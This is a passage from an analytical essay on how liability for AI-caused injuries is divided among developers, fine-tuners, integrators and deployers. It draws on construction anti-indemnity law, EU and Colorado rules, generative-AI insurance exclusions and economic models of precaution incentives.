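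| | Chain | Developer | Fine-tuner | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts as written | $0 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $1,840,000 |
| Chain must bear its own share | $300,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $1,540,000 |
| Developer can't use its cap | $0 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Both changes | $300,000 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |

The integrator should first check whether the cap covers contribution. Anthropic's cap applies to damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, and expressly includes negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's May 2025 cap applies to each party's total liability "under the Agreement". An integrator could argue that this wording excludes contribution, because the right to contribution comes from the general law and not from the agreement. With $740,000 at stake, it would be worth asking a lawyer to assess that argument.

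### Limits in general contract law

Some general rules restrict these terms, but they wouldn't help much in this case. In California, section 1668 of the Civil Code prevents a company from escaping responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this applies to terms that limit damages for wilful injury, not just those that exclude them. A developer that carelessly trained its model on a wrong figure hasn't caused a wilful injury, so a court would probably enforce its cap.

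England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 looks more promising, because it stops a business from excluding or limiting its liability for injury or death caused by its negligence. But the Court of Appeal read this rule narrowly in *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987). A plant hire firm had supplied an excavator and its driver to a quarry operator, and the driver's negligence killed a man. The court enforced hire terms that made the quarry operator bear the cost, because the victim's widow got her compensation either way and the terms only determined which business paid. A developer could argue that its liability cap also just divides the cost between businesses, without reducing the victim's compensation.

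An English court might still ask whether a cap in standard terms was reasonable, and could consider the companies' bargaining power and whether the developer could have bought insurance. But the integrator may not be able to challenge a cap this way, because Anthropic and OpenAI both put their British customers' contracts under Irish law. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 overrides a choice of foreign law only in limited circumstances, such as when a company imposed it mainly to avoid the Act.

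### Small software suppliers in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive does almost the opposite of an anti-indemnity statute. Article 12(2) lets a small software supplier avoid paying its share of a loss that its own defective component caused.

Normally, an integrator that has compensated the patient can claim from the maker of the defective component. It loses this right if the component maker was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the integrator waived the claim in their contract. Under EU definitions, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The staff and finances of linked companies count towards these limits, so a large AI company can't use the rule by selling its model through a small subsidiary.

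According to the directive's preamble, the aim is to support innovation by small software makers, and the injured person loses nothing because the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for its components anyway.

If the fine-tuner in the medication case had 12 employees and got a waiver, the integrator couldn't recover even the $100,000 that the fine-tuner can pay, so the integrator's bill would rise to $1,940,000. The size test in Article 12(2) applies only to the supplier, so the result would be the same even if the integrator also had only 12 employees.

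The waiver binds the integrator but not the patient, who can still sue the fine-tuner for the full $2,000,000. To have the integrator reimburse the whole amount, the fine-tuner would also need an indemnity.

It is uncertain whether a large developer could rely on a $60,000 liability cap, but most courts would probably enforce it if national law allowed it. The directive bans contract terms that reduce what a company owes the injured person, and otherwise leaves claims between companies largely to national law. An integrator could still argue that a rule allowing small suppliers to obtain waivers implies that large ones can't, and that a cap this low waives nearly everything.

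### Colorado's ban on some AI indemnities

Colorado already has something like an anti-indemnity rule for AI. On 14 May 2026 its governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's original AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and healthcare, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

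Suppose the pharmacy chain buys a tool to screen job applicants and sets it to prefer recent graduates. An older applicant sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law and wins $100,000. The court finds the chain 70 per cent at fault and the tool's developer 30 per cent. Even if the developer had promised to indemnify the chain for everything, the chain couldn't use that promise to recover its own $70,000 share. The statute makes such a term "contrary to public policy and void", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*. The developer couldn't use a contract to pass its $30,000 share to the chain either.

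The statute also requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes this as proportional fault without joint and several liability. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* says only that the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. The difference could matter to an applicant if the developer became insolvent and another Colorado rule would otherwise make the chain pay the developer's share.

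A developer isn't liable if the deployer used its tool in an unintended way. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* indicates that whether a use was intended also depends on how the developer documented, marketed and advertised the tool. A developer that advertises its product for hiring will therefore struggle to rely on terms that forbid using it for hiring decisions.

The ban covers promises to indemnify, defend or hold harmless. A developer's cap on its own liability isn't obviously one of these, although other companies in the chain could argue that a cap holds the developer harmless for any damages above it. Colorado's law may therefore have the same gap as the construction statutes. The gap is less serious in Colorado because a court that divides the damages by fault can order the developer to pay its $30,000 share directly to the applicant, who never agreed to the cap.

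### Should AI have its own anti-indemnity law?

Most integrators have even less room to bargain than the subcontractors that these statutes protect. They also know less about the risk, because they can't inspect the developer's training data, whereas an electrician can visit a site before promising to pay for accidents on it. Outside construction, many American states have similar laws for trucking contracts, and a few have them for oil wells. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict some of the terms that developers use to limit their liability to deployers.

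Defenders of freedom of contract can reply that two well-informed companies may have good reasons to put the whole risk on one of them. A hospital group might pay a large integrator extra to take all the liability, and it isn't clear why the law should stop them. A full indemnity also avoids an expensive dispute over shares of fault, which is the question AI evidence is worst at settling. In the medication case, perhaps nobody will ever prove whether the chain was 15 or 25 per cent at fault. A law that allowed only fault-based indemnities would make the companies litigate that percentage.

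A limit on caps would also raise prices. Suppose a developer has 1,000 integrators that each pay $60,000 a year. If one claim a year costs it an extra $740,000 because it has lost its cap, it needs another $740 from each integrator, or about 1 per cent more. With 20 such claims a year, the increase is about 25 per cent. Claims against AI developers are still too rare to show which figure is closer. The developer might spread the cost over all its customers, so that the maker of an app that writes birthday poems helps pay for the risks of one that recommends medicines, or it might refuse medical customers.

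A law that voided every liability cap would hurt some of the small firms it was supposed to protect. The integrator would like to get rid of the developer's cap, but a 12-person fine-tuner may need a cap of its own to stay in business.

It would make more sense to restrict only terms that a large company imposes on a smaller one. The EU's Data Act does something similar for data contracts. An unfair term on data access, or on liability for breaching data obligations, doesn't bind a business if another business imposed it unilaterally, but a term that both sides genuinely negotiated can stand. For AI, such a rule could prevent a developer from using its standard terms to cap its share of a personal injury claim, or to make the integrator pay for the developer's own negligence. The hospital group and its large integrator could still agree to any terms they chose.

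The rule would make developers pay only for the part of the harm that was their own fault. That would answer the objection they would probably raise, that they can't sell a general-purpose model for $60,000 a year and accept unlimited liability for what customers do with it. In its terms for federal agencies, OpenAI has already accepted uncapped liability for injuries caused by its negligence, so it would have to explain why it can't offer the same to a pharmacy chain's supplier.

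## Insurance, bonds and companies that cannot pay

A fine-tuner that has $100,000 can't pay a $500,000 claim, even under fairer contract terms. Many construction firms are also small and short of cash, so owners and legislatures have found ways to make someone else's money available. Most of these arrangements protect the owner or the other firms on the job, and only some help an outsider who gets hurt.

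### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't fully pay what a court says it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a model of accidents to study companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause.

Suppose the fine-tuner is strictly liable for the whole $2,000,000 injury. It could spend $30,000 on tests that would cut the chance of the injury from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, preventing $80,000 of expected harm. But if it has only $100,000 to lose, the tests would reduce its expected liability by just $4,000. It would need $750,000 in assets before the tests saved it as much as they cost. Under a negligence rule it would need $600,000, because a company that tested properly would owe nothing even if the injury still happened.

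The fine-tuner also has little reason to buy insurance. Cover for a 5 per cent risk of a $2,000,000 claim would cost at least $100,000, which is everything it has. For the same reason, its promise to indemnify the integrator for $2,000,000 is worth at most $100,000.

Legislatures can respond by making insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can weaken it when they can't. An insurer that sees the fine-tuner's test results can charge less if they are good. Without such information, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and the careless ones no longer have their own money at stake. Compulsory insurance can also shut out firms with few assets, including some that would have done useful work.

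### Liability insurance on a building project

A head contractor usually won't let an electrician start without proof of liability insurance. In Washington state, contractors need this insurance to register. The usual American policy, called commercial general liability, covers injuries to other people and damage to their property, but mostly not the cost of redoing the electrician's own bad work.

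Liability insurance does more for injured strangers than anything else on the list. If a loose ceiling panel hits a visitor and the electrician responsible is bankrupt, the insurer must still pay a valid claim. In the UK, a 2010 statute lets the visitor claim directly from an insolvent firm's insurer.

The head contractor normally also asks the electrician's insurer to add it to the policy as an "additional insured". The head contractor can then claim on the electrician's policy if the visitor sues it over the panel. This is much safer than relying on an indemnity from the electrician, who may have no money. The common American forms cover the head contractor only if the electrician at least partly caused the injury, and both firms share one policy limit. Texas's anti-indemnity statute also stops a head contractor from using this cover to get protection that the statute bans in an indemnity.

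On large projects, the owner or head contractor may buy wrap-up insurance, a single programme that covers nearly every firm on the site. One insurer then handles the claim for the falling panel, so the electrician's insurer and the head contractor's insurer don't have to argue over each firm's share. The cover often continues for years after completion, until the time limit for lawsuits has passed. But wrap-ups usually exclude companies that only supply materials, so the panel's manufacturer has to rely on its own insurance.

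### Bonds and retention

The Miller Act of 1935 requires the head contractor on all but small federal building jobs to provide two bonds. In each bond, a surety (usually an insurance company) guarantees one of the contractor's promises.

The performance bond protects the government. If the contractor abandons a half-built courthouse, the surety has to get it finished or pay the extra cost, up to the amount of the bond. The payment bond protects subcontractors and suppliers whom the contractor hasn't paid, because they can't put a lien on a federal building. It covers only companies near the top of the chain. In *MacEvoy v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a company that had sold materials to another supplier, rather than to a subcontractor, couldn't claim on the bond.

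A surety that pays a claim can recover the money from the contractor. It often requires the owners of small firms to guarantee the repayment personally, so they may lose their houses if the firm fails. These guarantees probably do more than most insurance to reduce the judgment-proof problem, but few people would start a fine-tuning company if they had to give one.

Owners also commonly hold back 5 or 10 per cent of each payment until the job is finished or the defects period ends. This is called retention, or retainage in the United States. It gives the head contractor a reason to come back and fix defects. Head contractors do the same to subcontractors, who can lose the money if the head contractor fails. Many lost theirs when the British firm Carillion collapsed in 2018.

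| Device | Whom it mainly protects | Can an injured visitor collect? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insured firm and people with claims against it | Yes |
| Additional-insured cover | The head contractor or owner | Yes, if the visitor wins against that firm |
| Wrap-up insurance | Every enrolled firm and people with claims against it | Yes |
| Performance bond | The owner | No |
| Payment bond | Unpaid subcontractors and suppliers | No |
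| Retention | The owner or head contractor | No |

Bonds and retention would therefore do little for the patient who got the wrong dose. Even if the integrator could hold back 5 per cent of the $60,000 it pays the developer each year, it would have only $3,000. Liability insurance is the construction safeguard most worth copying, but American insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies.

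### The new exclusions

For years, ordinary business policies didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers paid for AI-related losses because the wording didn't exclude them, an arrangement known as "silent AI".

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for harm arising out of generative AI. According to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

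ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", an association of insurance agents. The medication assistant easily fits this definition, so an integrator with CG 40 47 on its policy would probably have no cover for the patient's injury.

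The exclusion could apply even if the model worked properly, because American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. If the chain had the wrong weight on file for the patient, an insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because the patient got the dose from the assistant. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that no leading case had tested the exclusions by July.

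It's hard to tell how many policies contain generative AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions by April. But a filing only allows an insurer to use a form, and one insurer can file the same form in dozens of states, so the second article's title overstates the evidence. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were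 adopting them.

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. A pharmacy chain with such a policy may be covered for the wrong dose but might not find out until the patient sues.

The exclusions also affect builders. Of the 4,078 records, 3,955 concern types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. A roofer that used a chatbot for one estimate could lose its cover if the estimate contributed to an accident. A head contractor named as an additional insured on the roofer's policy would normally lose that cover too. In *What construction companies should know*, Gallagher, a large insurance broker, warns that such gaps can also affect whether a contractor complies with its contracts and qualifies to bid.

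An integrator might turn instead to its errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional or technical work. But Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of policy. As Big "I" quotes it, the exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity".

### Policies written for AI

A few specialist firms now sell the cover that other insurers are removing. Testudo, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers injuries caused by relying on AI output. Atrium, one of those insurers, gives the limit as $9.25 million per insured. Armilla AI (2026), another Lloyd's-backed seller, advertises up to $25 million per organisation, including for autonomous agents. Either limit would cover the patient's $2,000,000, though a small integrator may not be offered the maximum or be able to afford it.

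Testudo designed its policy for companies that use other companies' AI. Big "I" reported before the launch that Testudo would not yet insure AI developers, or companies that customise foundation models for particular applications. If those terms still apply, the pharmacy chain can buy the policy, but the fine-tuner can't and the integrator probably can't, even though these two are the companies most likely to run out of money.

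The policy is also "claims-made", so it generally covers only claims made while it is in force. If the chain drops the assistant and the policy in 2028, it may have no cover when a patient sues in 2029.

In August, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product filled the gap left by the exclusions. Admitted insurers are licensed by the state, and a state fund generally pays claims if they fail. Cover from Lloyd's usually lacks that protection. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally and the specialist sellers have a commercial interest in making the gap sound serious, but the filings show that it is at least opening.

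Insurers could make their customers safer. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents, which gives them good reason to monitor those customers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI site, gives cyber insurance as a model because insurers ask applicants detailed questions about their safeguards and charge less for good ones. Testudo, however, planned to sell its policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I". By Shavell's reasoning, skipping audits could make customers less careful.

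### Could one policy cover a whole AI product?

Both sellers quote limits for each insured company. A wrap-up policy for the medication assistant would instead cover the chain, the integrator and the fine-tuner together. The insurer would pay the patient, so it wouldn't matter much whether the chain was 15 or 25 per cent at fault or whether the fine-tuner could pay.

An insurer can price a wrap-up for a hospital wing because it knows the construction cost, the site and roughly when the work will end. For the assistant, the insurer could base the price on the number of dosage answers and cover one named model version for one year. The companies would have to tell the insurer before they changed the model or let the assistant renew prescriptions. That seems workable for a single product with a single purpose, but it would be much harder for a general chatbot, whose uses nobody can list.

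The developer would probably stay outside the policy, as the panel's manufacturer does. After paying the patient, the insurer could try to recover the developer's share, but an insurer normally takes over only the rights its customer had. If it relied on the integrator's rights, the developer's $60,000 liability cap could limit what it recovers. It might recover more through the chain's rights, because the chain never agreed to the cap.

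The bigger problem is that many products can fail at once. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated AI vision system passes an entire run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 medication assistants, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $2 million claim in a given year. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $20 million, and would receive more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years. If all 1,000 use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. The average annual cost is still $20 million, but the insurer now needs access to 100 times that amount.

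An insurer could spread its risk by insuring products built on different models, but there are few widely used model families. Construction insurers face the same problem when many buildings contain the same product. After the Grenfell fire, many British insurers excluded cladding or fire safety from architects' and engineers' policies, much as American insurers are now doing with AI.

Even the largest developers may not have enough cover. In its October filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies put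 worst cases in these documents partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. But Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

### Proposals for compulsory cover

In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The Parliament's draft limited compensation for death or injury to €2 million, shared among everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If 200 patients received wrong doses and a court treated the doses as one operation, the patients would get at most €10,000 each on average. The Commission never proposed the insurance requirement.

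A requirement like this would also be hard to meet while insurers are withdrawing. If only a few insurers sell the cover, they in effect decide which integrators can stay in business.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, proposes four policies to help the United States develop a robust market for AI insurance. A bigger market would make compulsory cover easier to buy.

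It still might not cope with losses that hit many companies at once. For those, Congress could borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the law behind the nuclear insurance pool that Hilbert cites. The Act covers American nuclear accidents in layers. The operator of each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about anything above that.

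This arrangement fits failures of a widely used model better than a wrap-up does. An ordinary policy could pay for one patient's wrong dose, and a pool funded by the largest developers could pay if the same fault injured thousands. The nuclear pool, though, collects from fewer than a hundred reactors, all of them licensed. The government could probably list the large AI developers in a similar way, but not every fine-tuner.

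## How the division of liability changes each company's incentive to prevent harm

Insurance and compensation funds pay for a wrong dose after it happens. Liability can also make a wrong dose less likely, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them. But when two companies could each help prevent the same accident, making one pay a larger share of the loss reduces the other's share, and so gives the other less reason to spend money on prevention.

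### A split that works and one that can't

Suppose an AI medication assistant has a 4 per cent chance each year of causing an injury that costs $1,000,000. The developer can spend $8,000 on extra dosage tests, which would cut the chance by two percentage points. The deployer, a pharmacy chain, can spend $5,000 to have a pharmacist check some of the answers, which would cut it by one point. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that both companies know them, can pay any claim and care only about their average costs.

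| Precautions taken | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Deployer's only | 3% | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Developer's only | 2% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| Both | 1% | $10,000 | $13,000 | $23,000 |

The total is lowest when both companies act. Whether they do depends on how the law divides the loss. If the developer bears a share *s*, its tests prevent $20,000 of expected harm but save the developer only its share of that. It will pay for them if:

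*s* × $20,000 > $8,000, so *s* must be above 40%

The deployer bears the rest, and its check prevents $10,000 of expected harm. It will pay for the check if:

(1 − *s*) × $10,000 > $5,000, so *s* must be below 50%

A 45 per cent share for the developer therefore gives both companies a reason to prevent harm. The developer spends $8,000 to save $9,000, and the deployer spends $5,000 to save $5,500. If the developer's share were 60 per cent, the deployer would save only $4,000 by spending $5,000, so it would skip the check.

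If the pharmacist costs $7,000 instead, the check is still worth having, because the total with both precautions is $25,000, compared with $28,000 for the developer's tests alone. But the deployer will pay for the check only if it bears more than 70 per cent of the loss, which means *s* must be below 30 per cent. The developer will run its tests only if *s* is above 40 per cent, so no split gets both companies to act. The best outcome possible with fixed shares is that the developer runs its tests and the deployer does nothing.

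In the first case, the two companies needed to bear 40 and 50 per cent of the loss to have reason to take their precautions. Both could be given the share they needed because the total was under 100 per cent. In the second case, they needed 40 and 70 per cent, which is more than the whole loss. Each extra company makes it harder to give every company a large enough share. If an integrator also had a useful precaution and needed to bear 20 per cent of the loss to take it, the shares would total 110 per cent even with the cheaper pharmacist.

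Contracts can also move the shares of liability far from where they should be. If the patient collects $1,000,000 from the deployer, and the contract caps the developer's liability at its annual fees of $60,000, the developer bears 6 per cent of the loss. Tests that cost the developer $8,000 would then save it only $1,200, so it would lose money by running them.

In theory, a legislature could make each company pay the full $1,000,000. Both would then take every worthwhile precaution. But together they would pay twice what the patient lost, so the extra money would have to go to the state or to the patient as a windfall. If it went to the state, the companies could save $1,000,000 by settling privately with the patient before the government learned of the accident.

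### When a careful company owes nothing

A negligence rule avoids this problem because what a company owes depends on how it behaved. Suppose the pharmacist still costs $7,000. A careful company owes nothing, a company that is the only careless one pays for the whole injury, and two careless companies split the bill equally.

If the developer runs its tests, a deployer that skips its check has a 2 per cent chance of owing $1,000,000, or $20,000 on average, so it would rather spend $7,000 on the check. If the deployer does its check, a developer that skips its tests has a 3 per cent chance of owing the same amount, or $30,000 on average, so it would rather spend $8,000 on the tests. Each company would also choose to be careful if the other were careless. Courts often make a careless defendant pay only for the harm its carelessness caused, but even then the $7,000 check would reduce the deployer's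 average liability by $10,000.

The patient does worse under this rule because, even when both companies are careful, there is still a 1 per cent chance of injury, and nobody has to pay for it. The law could fix that by making the developer pay unless the deployer skipped its check, in which case the deployer would pay everything. The developer would then bear the full loss whenever the deployer did its check, so the tests would be worth running. The deployer would do its check to avoid that $20,000. The patient would always get paid, and the court would have to decide only whether a pharmacist checked the answers, which a pharmacy can easily record.

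But this rule can lead to too much checking. A deployer would spend $15,000 on a check that prevents only $10,000 of harm, because without the check it would owe $20,000 on average. A court could refuse to require a check that costs more than the harm it prevents, but it would need to know how much harm that is.

The main difficulty with applying a negligence rule to AI is judging whether the developer tested enough. On a building site, a judge can find out whether there was a guardrail and has a good idea of what guardrails do. A court can order a developer to disclose its internal tests, but experts may still disagree about whether 5,000 dosage questions were enough, or whether another 5,000 would have found the mistake.

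Negligence liability can encourage care even if courts sometimes fail to recognise carelessness. In the example, a careless developer faces $30,000 in expected liability if courts always recognise its carelessness. If they recognise it half the time, the figure is $15,000, and the $8,000 tests are still worthwhile. If they recognise it only a quarter of the time, the figure falls to $7,500 and the developer skips the tests. Courts can also make the opposite mistake, and a developer that expects to be blamed however carefully it tests may spend too much on testing or stop selling to pharmacies.

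### What the companies could arrange themselves

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain without cost, they will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law holds responsible. Suppose the law puts the whole loss on the deployer. The developer's tests would cost $8,000 and save the deployer $20,000, so both would gain if the deployer paid the developer $12,000 to run them. If the law put the whole loss on the developer, the developer could give the deployer a $7,500 discount for doing its $5,000 check. The injury is equally unlikely in both cases, and the law affects only which company pays the other.

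This works only if the deployer can tell whether the developer ran the tests. Otherwise, the developer can take the $12,000 and skip them. With the cheaper pharmacist, the companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to split any loss 45 to 55, because taking care would then be in each company's own interest. If the pharmacist costs $7,000, no split would lead both to take care, so the contract has to require the precautions themselves. The companies then need the same information about each other's care that a court would.

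Bargaining also costs money. The tests produce a net gain of $12,000, so if the lawyers charge $15,000, there will be no deal. A head contractor and an electrician have to negotiate a contract anyway, so they can write a safety precaution into it, and the head contractor can check on site that it is being followed. A pharmacy chain and a developer usually have no contract with each other in which to include such a precaution.

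When many companies deploy the same model, each would also prefer that the others pay to make it safer. Suppose better testing would cost $500,000 and save each of 1,000 deployers $20,000. The testing would be worth $20 million altogether, but no single deployer would pay for it. The developer could pay for the testing by charging each deployer $500 more, provided deployers could see that the new model was safer.

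Developers have more bargaining power than their customers, but this mainly affects who gets the money and has less effect on the incentive to prevent harm. A dominant developer can keep most of the gain from a safer model by raising its price, so it has a reason to offer one to customers who will pay for it. The companies' finances matter more than their bargaining power, because a fine-tuner with few assets can't credibly promise to cover a large loss.

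Finally, the patient takes no part in the negotiation, and the two companies will bargain only over losses that one of them expects to bear. If only 40 per cent of injured patients make a claim, the pharmacist's check, which costs $5,000, saves the companies only $4,000 between them. They then have no reason to include it in a contract, however little the contract costs to write.

### Models in which only downstream companies are responsible

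*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models an AI chain in more detail. A professional, such as a doctor, must choose between a safe option and a risky one that may harm other people. An AI system recommends one of them, but it sometimes hallucinates, and its advice is then no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations but not all. The developer has already decided how much to invest in accuracy, and nobody outside the company can see the amount.

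If only the professional is liable, the professional checks the advice exactly when it is worth checking. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it doesn't pay for mistakes and can't charge more for accuracy that customers can't see. If only the developer is liable, it invests, but less than would be ideal. The professional then tends to check too little and take too many risks, unless a bad result would badly damage their reputation, in which case they may even become too cautious.

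The better liability rule depends on how reliable the AI already is. With the values used in one of the paper's graphs, a liable professional wouldn't take the risk if the system was reliable less than about 14 per cent of the time, would check favourable advice between about 14 and 89 per cent, and would follow the advice without checking above that. De Chiara and colleagues found that making the professional liable can be the better choice only in such a middle range, where it leads to useful checking. Once the system is accurate enough that nobody would check it, making the developer liable is better because it at least encourages further improvement.

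Another possible rule would make the developer liable only if the professional checked the advice. This leads to too much checking, as in the example of the $15,000 pharmacist. Sharing the loss gives each side part of the incentive it needs, but increasing the professional's share weakens the developer's incentive to invest.

If customers can observe how accurate a system is, however, making only the professional liable leads to the right amount of both investment and checking, because the developer can charge more for a more accurate system. Independent testing of models therefore looks unusually valuable. It could give developers much of the same incentive as liability, without courts having to divide liability between companies. A developer can also show confidence in its product by promising to cover claims. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying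 customers against copyright claims could work this way. Developers' standard indemnities don't cover injuries, so they give a pharmacy no similar reassurance about dosages.

The prediction that developers would invest nothing in preventing harm is too strong, because the economic model leaves out reputation. Real developers want repeat customers, and they would lose sales after a well-publicised overdose even if a contract protected them from the claim. The prediction is more plausible for rare mistakes, which customers may never connect to a particular AI model.

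*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines minimum safety standards instead of liability. In the simplest version of its model, a general-purpose developer brings a product to some level of safety, and a downstream specialist can then make it safer. Safer products earn more money, which the two companies share. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

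In a simple numerical example, the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and have the same costs. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer knows the specialist must meet this minimum even without help, so it contributes nothing, and the specialist provides all 0.49 units itself. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, while the developer's rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

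A lower minimum can reduce safety further. On the same assumptions, a standard of 0.38 would also lead the developer to stop contributing, and the product's safety would fall to 0.38. A standard of 0.3 would change nothing, because the developer would earn more by continuing to invest. A standard at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 can't make the product less safe.

The best results in the model come from regulating both companies. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and, with equal revenue shares, each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could agree to this without a regulator, but neither could trust the other. Once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues think this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

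These results don't carry over directly to liability. A specialist that has met a minimum standard gains nothing from the regulator by going further, whereas a company that is liable for injuries saves money each time it prevents one. But a negligence rule can work like a minimum standard. If courts excused any pharmacy chain that put a short warning on its assistant, a chain might add the warning and do nothing else. The model also assumes that buyers will pay more for safety, which is optimistic when they can't measure it.

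*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one foundation model provider and two competing firms that fine-tune its model. The paper studies competition policy and computing subsidies. Its model contains no accidents or damages, so it makes no prediction about what happens when only downstream firms carry safety duties. In the model, when downstream firms compete harder on price, they earn less from improving their products and use less data for fine-tuning. If part of that data would have made the product safer, fierce price competition could work against the incentive to prevent harm that liability gives these firms. The paper doesn't test this extension of its model.

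### Evidence from building sites

There is little evidence from construction on how liability affects harm prevention, even though American states have had different liability rules for decades and comparing them should provide better evidence than models. Much of the evidence that does exist comes from people with a stake in the answer.

The best-known study, *The Costs of Labor Law 240 on New York's Economy* (Hattery, Geddes and Kay, 2013), examines section 240, New York's scaffold law. It compared non-fatal injury rates in industries that the law affects, such as roofing and house building, with rates in industries it affects little or not at all, such as manufacturing and retail. It then tested whether the gap between the two groups was larger in New York than in other states from 2000 to 2010. It estimated that the law caused about 5.5 extra injuries a year for every 1,000 full-time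 workers, or 677 injuries a year in total.

Their explanation was that the law weakens employers' incentives to invest in safety. Richard Hurd, a labour relations professor at Cornell, called this counterintuitive in Insurance Journal's *Study Suggesting N.Y. Scaffold Law Causes Injuries Misuses Statistical Techniques* (2014), because employers that have to pay for injuries should want to prevent them. But if the law moves the loss to the owner and the head contractor, the subcontractor that puts up the scaffold may bear less of it and take less care, as the pharmacy chain did when the developer's share was too high. Owners and head contractors can often recover the money from the subcontractor, however, so it is unclear in theory whether the law weakens the incentive to prevent injuries.

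The study's statistical evidence is weak too. New York's law didn't change during those 11 years, so the study can't compare injuries before and after. Anything else unusual about construction in New York would look like an effect of the law. The Center for Popular Democracy's *Fatally Flawed* (2014) suggests that New York may have more work at height, and that its construction workers may be more likely to belong to unions, which makes them more likely to report injuries. The estimate is also statistically significant only in the last of the study's four calculations, which adjusts for similarities between observations from the same state. That adjustment is unreliable when only one state has the law.

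According to the Center for Popular Democracy, a group campaigning for limits on lawsuits paid $82,800 for the study through an affiliate. The study's critics also have interests. The Center's *Scaffold Law Debate Heats Up Over Dueling Reports on Safety and Costs* notes that the state's trial lawyers' association and labour unions help fund the Center.

Illinois offers a better test, because it repealed a similar law in 1995. Hattery and colleagues give these average numbers of fatal falls per 100,000 construction workers:

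| Period | Illinois | New York | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
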